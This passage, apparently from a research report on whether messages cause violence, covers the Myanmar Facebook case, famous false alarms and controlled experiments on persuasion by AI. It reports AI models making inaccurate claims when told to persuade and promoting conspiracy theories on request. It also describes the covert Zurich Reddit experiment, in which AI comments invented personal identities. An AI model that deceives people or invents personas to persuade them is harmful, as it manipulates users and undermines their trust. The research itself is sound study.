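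This is fairly good evidence that the radio changed more than outward behavior. It isn't conclusive, because villagers in a police state might not have believed a researcher who said their choices were private. If the radio also reminded listeners that the government was watching, they might have been more careful in both versions of the game. The study also measured trust in peacetime, so it doesn't show how the same people would behave if a government again ordered them to kill.

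### Myanmar

The harm in Myanmar was far greater than in any of these social media studies, but the evidence about social media's role in causing it is much weaker. After militants from the mostly Muslim Rohingya minority attacked police posts in August 2017, the army killed and raped Rohingya civilians and burned their villages. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and recommended that prosecutors investigate senior generals for genocide.

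For most internet users in Myanmar at the time, Facebook was the internet. Monks, politicians and officers used it to describe the Rohingya as invaders, terrorists and animals. In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role". The mission was more careful in its report that September. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", but called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

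In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages linked to the army, including the commander-in-chief's. Together they had almost 12 million followers. In November, after commissioning an outside assessment, it admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence. We can't tell from this admission how many people would have died if the company had done more.

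There is no good way to isolate Facebook's effect in Myanmar by comparing towns, because it spread across the country within a few years, as the price of mobile phone cards collapsed, while political reform and religious tension were changing the same towns. Mass expulsion clearly did not require social media. The army had driven some 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991–92, before Facebook existed, and violence in 2012 displaced well over 100,000 people, when very few people in the country were online. But the army killed more Rohingya in 2017, and expelled them faster, than ever before.

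The clearest link between a post and a riot comes from Mandalay, Myanmar, in July 2014. The nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu shared a false accusation that a Muslim tea shop owner had raped a Buddhist employee. Crowds gathered, and two men died in the riots that followed. The authorities blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew at about the same time, and the violence subsided. This resembles the German internet failures, but it is a single case, and the curfew may also explain the decline. Other alarming messages in Myanmar, including chain messages in 2017, spread widely with little violence.

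In 2017, soldiers acting on orders did most of the killing. Facebook may have influenced them less than it influenced the wider public, whose hostility to the Rohingya made the campaign easier to carry out and politically safe. If so, a study that compared villages with and without Facebook would have missed Facebook's main effect.

### What an average effect leaves out

Each natural experiment estimates a message's average effect across the places studied. Even if that average is accurate, it may provide little evidence about whether a text could start a massacre where none was under way.

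One reason is that an average can hide very uneven effects. Suppose a broadcast reaches 100 towns. In 99 of them nothing happens, but in the last it sets off a chain like the one in Granovetter's square and adds 99 rioters. The average effect is about one rioter per town, the same as if the broadcast had added one rioter everywhere, but the concentrated effect is much more dangerous. In Russia, the average for all cities also hid a substantial effect in the most nationalistic ones. Bursztyn and his colleagues could find it because they had election results from before VK existed, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a town is to a massacre.

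As in Rwanda, the violence in these cases was already happening. The LRA had been fighting for two decades before the first messages studied, and attacks on refugees in Germany were frequent throughout the period. A finding that a message raised attacks by 35%, or cut deaths by 15%, describes a change in violence that had other causes. A 35% increase on zero attacks is still zero, but this doesn't show that messages are safe in a peaceful town. Neither study provides evidence on whether a message could produce the first attack, which may depend on different things, such as whether anyone has weapons or expects the police to intervene.

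Like the estimate for RTLM, these averages leave out any effect that is the same everywhere. If a false report led a president to order killings across the whole country, villages that had received the report would suffer as much as villages that had not, and comparing them would give an estimated effect of zero.

Finally, massacres are so rare that a study could miss the effect of even a very dangerous text. A peaceful village might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a massacre in a given year, and a broadcast might raise this tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. A researcher who followed 1,000 villages with the broadcast and 1,000 without it for a year would expect one massacre in the first group and probably none in the second. About 37% of the time, there would be none in the first group either, and the study would find no effect.

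## False messages that did little harm

Historians study the Tonkin intercepts and the Kanto rumours because people died after them. A list of such cases can't show how often a false message leads to disaster, because it leaves out the false messages that did little harm.

### How failures change the estimate

Suppose a historian finds that ten massacres in one country each followed a false warning of an attack. To estimate how dangerous such warnings are, the historian also needs to know how many false warnings had no effect.

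| False warnings with no massacre | All false warnings | Share followed by a massacre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Every row has the same ten massacres, but the danger differs by a factor of 1,000. Even the correct share of warnings would not measure their effect, since some of the massacres might have happened without the warnings.

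A historian who has no record of the warnings that failed can also misjudge which warnings are dangerous. Suppose eight of the ten warnings that preceded massacres gave a date for the supposed attack, so that a date looks like a sign of danger. If 792 of the 990 harmless warnings also gave a date, the risk is 1% with or without one. If only 92 of the harmless warnings did, the risk is 8% with a date and about 0.2% without. She can't tell which is true by studying the massacres more closely.

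False messages that do little harm are hard to count because they rarely lead to a trial or an inquiry. In February 1949, a bored radio announcer in Willmar, Minnesota, falsely reported that a carload of wild animals had broken loose in the town. Parents ran out to fetch their children, and a man armed with rifles hurried to police headquarters. Time magazine mentioned this at the end of an article about a deadly hoax in Ecuador.

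Well-documented failures are also unusual, because something about them attracted journalists or investigators. They can't give us the missing total, but they can help explain why a false message didn't do more harm.

### Martians in New Jersey and Quito

On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. Welles moved the invasion to New Jersey and told much of the story through fake news bulletins. The next day, newspapers reported panic across the country.

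The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people heard Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast and that it frightened about a million of them, according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. In Slate (2013), Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that the broadcast fooled almost nobody. A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. None said they were listening to a news broadcast.

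Cantril relied on a survey taken six weeks after the broadcast, which produced an audience estimate more than twice as large as any other. He defended the survey because it included small communities and homes without telephones, but admitted that newspaper stories might have influenced people's answers. Pooley and Socolow also object that he treated listeners who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" as if they had panicked.

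The telephone survey reached about 100 households that were listening to the play, and none said it was news. If 3% of such households had thought it was news, the chance of finding none among 100 would be only about 5%, so the result is hard to reconcile with mass panic. But the survey would have missed anyone who had already run out of the house, and the callers asked people what they were listening to, not whether they were afraid.

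The play did frighten some people. The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015) describes a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to escape the Martians. But Cantril's researchers found that a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock was false, and nobody has ever confirmed a death caused by the play.

Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was taking their advertising. Their version later influenced research on genocide. *The Role of Radio in the Rwandan Genocide* (Kellow and Steeves, 1998) accepted that over a million Americans had reacted to *The War of the Worlds* with severe fright or panic, and used Cantril's findings to help interpret RTLM's broadcasts. Treating *The War of the Worlds* as a cause of mass panic makes radio look more dangerous than it was.

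Few Americans heard the play, and anyone who doubted it could turn to another station within seconds. Those who believed it had no one nearby to attack, whereas the people accused in the Tokyo rumours of 1923 lived in the same streets.

At least six people died after Radio Quito broadcast a version of the play in Ecuador on 12 February 1949. The station interrupted a live concert to report that Martians had landed near Cotocollao, a village just north of the capital. According to the Miami Herald's *In Ecuador, after the green men from Mars invaded*, an actor played the archbishop of Quito, and real police and firefighters set out for the village.

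The killing began only after the station admitted that the story was fiction. An angry crowd set fire to its building, which also housed the newspaper *El Comercio*, killing people inside. By some accounts the crowd blocked the firefighters, and by others the police could not help because they were in Cotocollao. Time reported 15 dead. The Herald-Journal's *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949) reported at least six dead and 15 injured, so Time may have mistaken the number of injured for the number of dead.

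*Los restos de la memoria* (Rodrigo-Mendizábal, 2021) suggests that listeners found an invasion believable because Peru had invaded Ecuador in 1941. In the script, a government minister recalls a time when the country's ammunition did not fit its rifles. Only part of the script survives, in a 1982 novel that Leonardo Páez, who co-wrote the script, published partly to clear his name, so it is weak evidence of what listeners heard.

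In Quito, the denial seems to have made matters worse. Listeners believed it, stopped fearing the Martians and turned on the people who had deceived them, whose building was in the city center.

### The hacked Associated Press account

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to post a false report of two blasts at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index of American share prices fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500, a broader index, lost $136.5 billion in value. Prices recovered within minutes.

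At 1:12, the Associated Press denied the false tweet about explosions at the White House (Associated Press, 2013). The White House press secretary soon told reporters that the president was fine (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013). Traders could also have noticed that the story was missing from AP's own news wire (DW, *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*).

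*Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) describes prices falling for a couple of minutes and recovering in about the same time. If that timing is right, prices may have begun to rise before AP's formal denial, perhaps because traders had checked elsewhere or seen warnings from AP's staff. The paper attributes the fall partly to trust in AP and in Twitter's mark for verified accounts. Trading software can act on a false report before anyone has time to doubt it, and the paper suggests that automated trading made the fall worse.

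The hoax deceived the market, but most of the damage was reversible. Share prices as a whole recovered, though some investors who sold at the bottom lost money. If a government had responded to the same message with an air strike, it could not have undone the strike five minutes later.

### A nuclear warning to Israel

On 20 December 2016, the website AWD News published an invented story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack on Pakistan if it sent troops to Syria, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

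The story's opening paragraph gave Asif a reason to doubt it. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) points out that the headline attributed the threat to Israel's defence minister, but the first paragraph attributed it to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon. Ya'alon had left office in May. A Pakistani foreign ministry official complained that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*.

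Israel's defence ministry said the next day that the story was "entirely false", and Asif deleted his tweet. He had only issued a warning, and Israel answered with a correction rather than a threat. The two countries were not in a military confrontation at the time, so neither had reason to take the other's words as a sign of imminent attack.

It was mostly luck that Asif made his mistake during a quiet week. Meyer, in *Fake News, Real Consequences*, warns that a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. Officials might check more carefully when the stakes are higher, but they would also have less time and more reason to expect a threat. Officials did not check adequately before the Tonkin air strikes or the invasion of Iraq, even though the stakes were high.

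### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to mobile phones across the state. The agency warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter and added, "this is not a drill".

The agency was running a drill. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, presented the findings of Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigators to a Senate committee. The recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" three times, but also the words "this is not a drill". The officer on duty said he had believed the attack was real. He could send the alert alone, and since nobody else shared his mistake, requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert. Phone companies passed it on within seconds and had no discretion to question it.

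According to MPR News (2018), the agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, but did not post a denial on social media until 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The agency did not send a correction to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Its checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alarm, and calls from the public overwhelmed its staff, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

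In the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most survey respondents said they had looked for more information before taking shelter. About 16% had seen and shared a tweet from Hawaii congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard saying the alert was a mistake. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so they probably overestimated how many people checked online. But University of Delaware researchers also found far less panic than they had expected, according to the Associated Press (2018).

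The alert still did some harm. A study of more than a million tweets, described by UC Irvine, found that many people's anxiety lasted for days. Respondents to the Georgia survey said they would trust a future missile warning less than a tsunami warning. As in Glaeser's model, a false story may lead people to discount a true one. Anyone who stops to check a real missile warning loses time to take shelter.

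American retaliation would have been a much greater danger than panic. But the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the US Pacific Command, the military headquarters responsible for notifying Hawaii of a real missile, quickly established that there was no threat. It had information independent of the state's alert, whereas Johnson in 1964 relied on the same mistaken reports that had started the alarm.

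### Rival warnings in Myanmar

In early September 2017, while Myanmar's army was attacking the Rohingya in Rakhine State, chain messages spread through the rest of the country on Facebook Messenger. Buddhists read that Muslims were preparing major violence for 11 September, and Muslims read the same about Buddhists. Both versions urged people to get ready to resist, according to the fact-finding mission's report to the UN Human Rights Council.

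Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) wrote in an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the messages had caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents, but no bloodshed. This is surprising if fear of attack easily leads to violence, as de Figueiredo and Weingast's account suggests.

These messages may have done little harm because many recipients did not know who had sent them, whereas parents in India often received kidnapping warnings from people they knew. These messages also named a date several days ahead, which gave local people time to calm their neighbours. The letter credits the resilience of communities and the work of peacebuilding and interfaith groups. This is plausible, but the organisations behind it had reason to value such work, and they did not compare places with and without it.

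Zuckerberg said Facebook's systems had detected and stopped the messages, according to BuzzFeed. The organisations replied that they had detected the messages themselves. Messenger had no way to report a message, so they emailed Facebook on 9 September, three days after the warnings began circulating. Facebook's response may have slowed the messages just before the 11th, but by then they had reached the whole country.

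Whether the messages failed depends on what their senders wanted. *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military*, a New York Times article, cites two people who said military intelligence had spread both versions. Researchers quoted in the article thought the aim was to make people feel that only the army could protect them. If they are right, the messages succeeded, because they caused fear and did not need to cause a riot. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute argues that the messages seem designed to start violence between the two communities, in which case they largely failed.

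### Time and trust

Some of these protections work only if people have enough time to use them, and others only if people trust the source of a correction.

| Protection | Where it helped | Does it depend on time? | Does it depend on trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second channel | Other radio stations in 1938; Pacific Command's own information in 2018 | Yes, from seconds to minutes | Yes, in the other channel |
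| A quick denial | AP in 2013; Israel in 2016 | Yes, from minutes to a day | Yes, in whoever issues it |
| Local peacemakers | Probably Myanmar in 2017 | Yes, several days | Yes, in the peacemakers |
| No organised group ready to act | The United States in 1938; probably Myanmar outside Rakhine | No | No |
| Luck | Pakistan's warning in a quiet week | No | No |

The faster people can act on a false message, the sooner a denial must reach them. Hawaii's agency took 13 minutes to publicly deny its alert. That might be fast enough to stop a crowd that needs an evening to gather, but it would be too late for an official who had ten minutes to decide whether to launch a missile.

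A correction is most convincing when it comes from the source that people originally believed. AP could calm the market partly because investors trusted it, which was also why the hoax had worked. McGinnis recommended that agencies correct false alerts over the same systems they used to send them. But this is impossible if an attacker still controls the system, and it doesn't help if the source meant to deceive. Myanmar's army had no reason to correct rumours that its intelligence officers had spread.

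A false message that many people believe and nobody corrects in time can still do little harm if there is no organised group to act on it. Americans who believed the 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast could do little except run, pray or call the police, whereas the men listening to RTLM in Kigali in April 1994 were already standing at roadblocks with weapons.

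## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

Experiments on AI persuasion record what participants believe beforehand and choose at random who is exposed to the persuasion. Neither was done for the 1938 broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation with an AI that argues for one side. A control group talks with an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the groups, in points on that scale.

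A few of these experiments also measure what people do afterwards, which is more relevant to violence than a change of opinion.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

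A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions by about 9 points, while a fixed 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1. Leaflets and radio broadcasts are also fixed texts, so an AI that can answer objections has an advantage over them. In this respect a chatbot is more like the people who recruited most of Straus's perpetrators in person than like RTLM, though a recruiter who is physically present can also threaten people.

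Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers predicted that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the best models of the time would be only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which possible reply would change a reader's opinion most. Letting it choose each reply added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models, which had averaged 7.3. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, this raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore have its own persuasive AI without the safeguards on commercial models.

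The instructions given to a model mattered too. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the reader's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction.

Personalisation added only 0.43 points. Some versions of the AI received a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and party. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results are evidence against the fear that an AI can find the one argument that will work on each reader. However, a chatbot could collect far more information about someone over months of conversation than these models received.

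Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. In fact-checking, 81% of all the AI claims were rated more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehoods may be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason the AI persuades. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

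Combining the most effective models, instructions and training would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate. Someone who asks an AI only to persuade may therefore also get false claims.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that telling models to rely on information made some more persuasive but made OpenAI's less persuasive. Their two experiments included 19,145 people. For GPT-4.1, the instruction cut the persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

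They also compared AI with political advertising. Conversations with four AI models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted a minute at most, while in a typical conversation the AI wrote about 600 words over seven exchanges. Some of the AI's advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

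Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to change. In an experiment published in *Nature* at the same time as the *Science* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. People who already preferred the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive. Experiments around elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results.

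Nature Asia (2025) points out that these voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different. Knowing this might have put them on their guard. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with ChatGPT on economic misconceptions, suggests that people resist an AI more when they think it takes sides. People who use a propagandist's chatbot might not be warned that it is trying to persuade them.

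### AI against human persuaders

A propagandist who already employs good writers gains little from an AI unless it is better than they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders by connecting each participant to one or the other without saying which. Each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes.

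| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. No one tested, in any group, was clearly more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a person.

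The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a debater's speed, its lead over the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world, fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6.

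The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 with the limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation *r* = 0.05).

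This advantage matters less for rumours, which need only a few words. The human persuaders in these experiments were also all strangers to their readers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may not have the same advantage over people readers already trust.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. An AI tried to persuade British participants to sign, in conversations that averaged about seven minutes. Signers had to give their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments included 14,779 people.

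In September 2025, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, and participants gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. In March 2026, with a partly new set of models and different instructions, the increase in signing was 19.7 points.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions more than any other strategy but produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. An AI that could combine all the strategies produced the largest, 23.7 points.

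These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few comparisons. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% range from about −0.6 to 0.8. All the strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, which left little variation for changes of opinion to explain. Still, the same 15 combinations were enough to reveal a strong relationship (0.87) between how much people said they had learned and how far their opinions moved. Learning had no such relationship with signing. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so they can't show whether the people who signed were the ones who changed their minds.

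Comparing supporters with everyone else provides better evidence. Conversations with the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who had.

This experimental result is the most relevant to the historical cases. VK had a clear effect on hate crime only in Russian cities where a xenophobic party had already done well, and RTLM broadcast to militias that were already prepared to kill. An experiment that measured only opinions could easily miss an effect on audiences like these, because people who already agree strongly can't agree much more.

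But signing a petition is very different from joining a mob. It is legal and takes about a minute, and participants could do it on the same screen. They could also do it alone, whereas most people in Granovetter's square riot only after others have started. The petition experiments are therefore evidence about mobilisation but not about coordination.

They also don't show that AI is better at this than a person or a leaflet. The control group spent its time on subjects such as recycling, so some of the effect may come from just thinking about the cause for seven minutes.

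In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type their appeals, so the result doesn't show how they would have done face to face.

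### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

Many of the false stories in the historical cases were conspiracy theories, including the Protocols and the rumour that nobles had hired brigands. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it.

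The AI was about as good at promoting false beliefs as at correcting them. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Its safeguards made little difference because it complied in 97% of conversations when asked to promote the theory.

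Simply telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments worked better. It then raised belief in the theory by just 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. In about 15% of conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, and it often argued against it. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and a fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find little wrong.

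Newer models had widely varying effects on belief. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

In the first experiment, participants whom the AI had misled then had a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This is encouraging, but few of the false messages in the historical cases were corrected this well. The AI's correction came at once, it dealt with each claim, and participants had little choice but to read it. The participants had also been unsure about the theory beforehand, whereas many readers of the Protocols already believed in a Jewish conspiracy.

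The experiment with newer models showed another gap between belief and action. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. After an AI argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 points.

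A rumour needs people to repeat it, so an AI may not start one if it changes people's private beliefs but leaves them reluctant to share those beliefs. But the posts were hypothetical, and people may be more careful in public than among friends. The Indian parents who forwarded kidnapping warnings to their relatives were trying to protect children and had less reason to worry about their reputations.

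AI can also counter new conspiracy theories before much is known about an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, conversations with an AI about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points compared with conversations about something else. A list of the known facts was less effective. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI urged caution more and relied less on evidence.

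This could help fill the kind of information gap that MPs blamed for false claims after the Southport murders. But the researchers ran their experiments 3 to 11 days after the attacks, whereas the first riot in Southport began the day after the stabbings.

The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, and the conversations had no effect on it. Average support was only about 12 out of 100 even in the control group, which left little room for a reduction. The result provides no evidence about whether an AI could increase support, because the conversations were meant to calm people down.

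### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to write comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

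For some comments, the researchers used other AI models to guess a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The AI wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another AI picked one to publish. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience, that the AI could not have had.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers' draft paper was no longer available online.

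The experiment shows that AI accounts could take part in a real forum for four months and get replies from users who weren't paid to read their comments. It doesn't reliably measure persuasion. Users awarded the accounts "deltas", the forum's marks for comments that changed someone's view, but the released archive doesn't show which model or method produced each comment. People who post their views on ChangeMyView are also asking others to change their minds, so they may be easier to persuade than most.

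An AI using false identities could gain some of the trust that made the historical rumours credible, although a stranger on Reddit is much less familiar than a neighbour or relative.

### Attention, time and rare acts

In nearly all the other experiments, researchers paid people to take part. This makes it hard to predict what would happen if a propagandist sent messages to strangers. If one recipient in 1,000 stayed for a seven-minute conversation, a million messages would lead to 1,000 conversations and, at the rate in the March 2026 petition experiment, about 200 extra signatures. The owner of a popular chatbot would have less trouble getting people to talk, because users start the conversations themselves.

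The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, which had the longest follow-up, participants rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, the effect on donations had disappeared.

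People need to stay persuaded for only a few hours to take part in a riot, so the fading of persuasion offers little protection once a crowd has gathered. Fading is more reassuring for slow campaigns of hatred, but RTLM broadcast every day for a year, and none of these experiments tested the effect of daily conversations over many months.

Even if researchers could ethically test incitement to violence, an experiment of the usual size would probably miss the effect, just as a comparison of villages can miss a rise in massacres. In the March 2026 petition experiment, about 8,000 people talked with a persuasive AI. If such a conversation doubled the share of people willing to attack someone, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the expected number among those 8,000 would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. Researchers could not distinguish that increase from chance, but the same increase across a country of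 50 million would mean 5,000 more people willing to attack someone.

The participants were also members of the public, with no power to order an attack. Their failure to notice false claims gives some reason to worry that officials who read AI summaries would miss them too, but it is weak evidence. Officials have expert staff and other sources, which the participants lacked. But officials may also have less time and, like the analysts who trusted Curveball, firm beliefs about an enemy that a false report seems to confirm.

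## AI text in real attacks, unrest and influence campaigns

Outside the laboratory, evidence about AI and violence comes from criminal trials, lawsuits, journalists and AI companies. The companies and the people suing them both have a stake in what the evidence shows, and most conversations with AI are private.

When a chatbot user attacks someone, critics may claim that the chatbot encouraged the attack, that it helped plan the attack, or that its maker knew of the danger and failed to warn anyone. These claims need different evidence. Encouragement is a kind of persuasion or mobilisation, while help with planning provides know-how. A company that failed to warn the police may be at fault even if its chatbot wrote nothing harmful.

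### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged her account, staff had reviewed it, and OpenAI had closed it in June 2025. The company did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. She also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

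Both sides agree that OpenAI closed the account and did not call the police, but they disagree about what its staff recommended. OpenAI considered alerting the police at the time, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The victims' families and other plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account thought its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's government, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected this advice. No court has tested these allegations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

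In some of the lawsuits, the plaintiffs allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). His denial does not settle whether the reviewers wanted to call the police.

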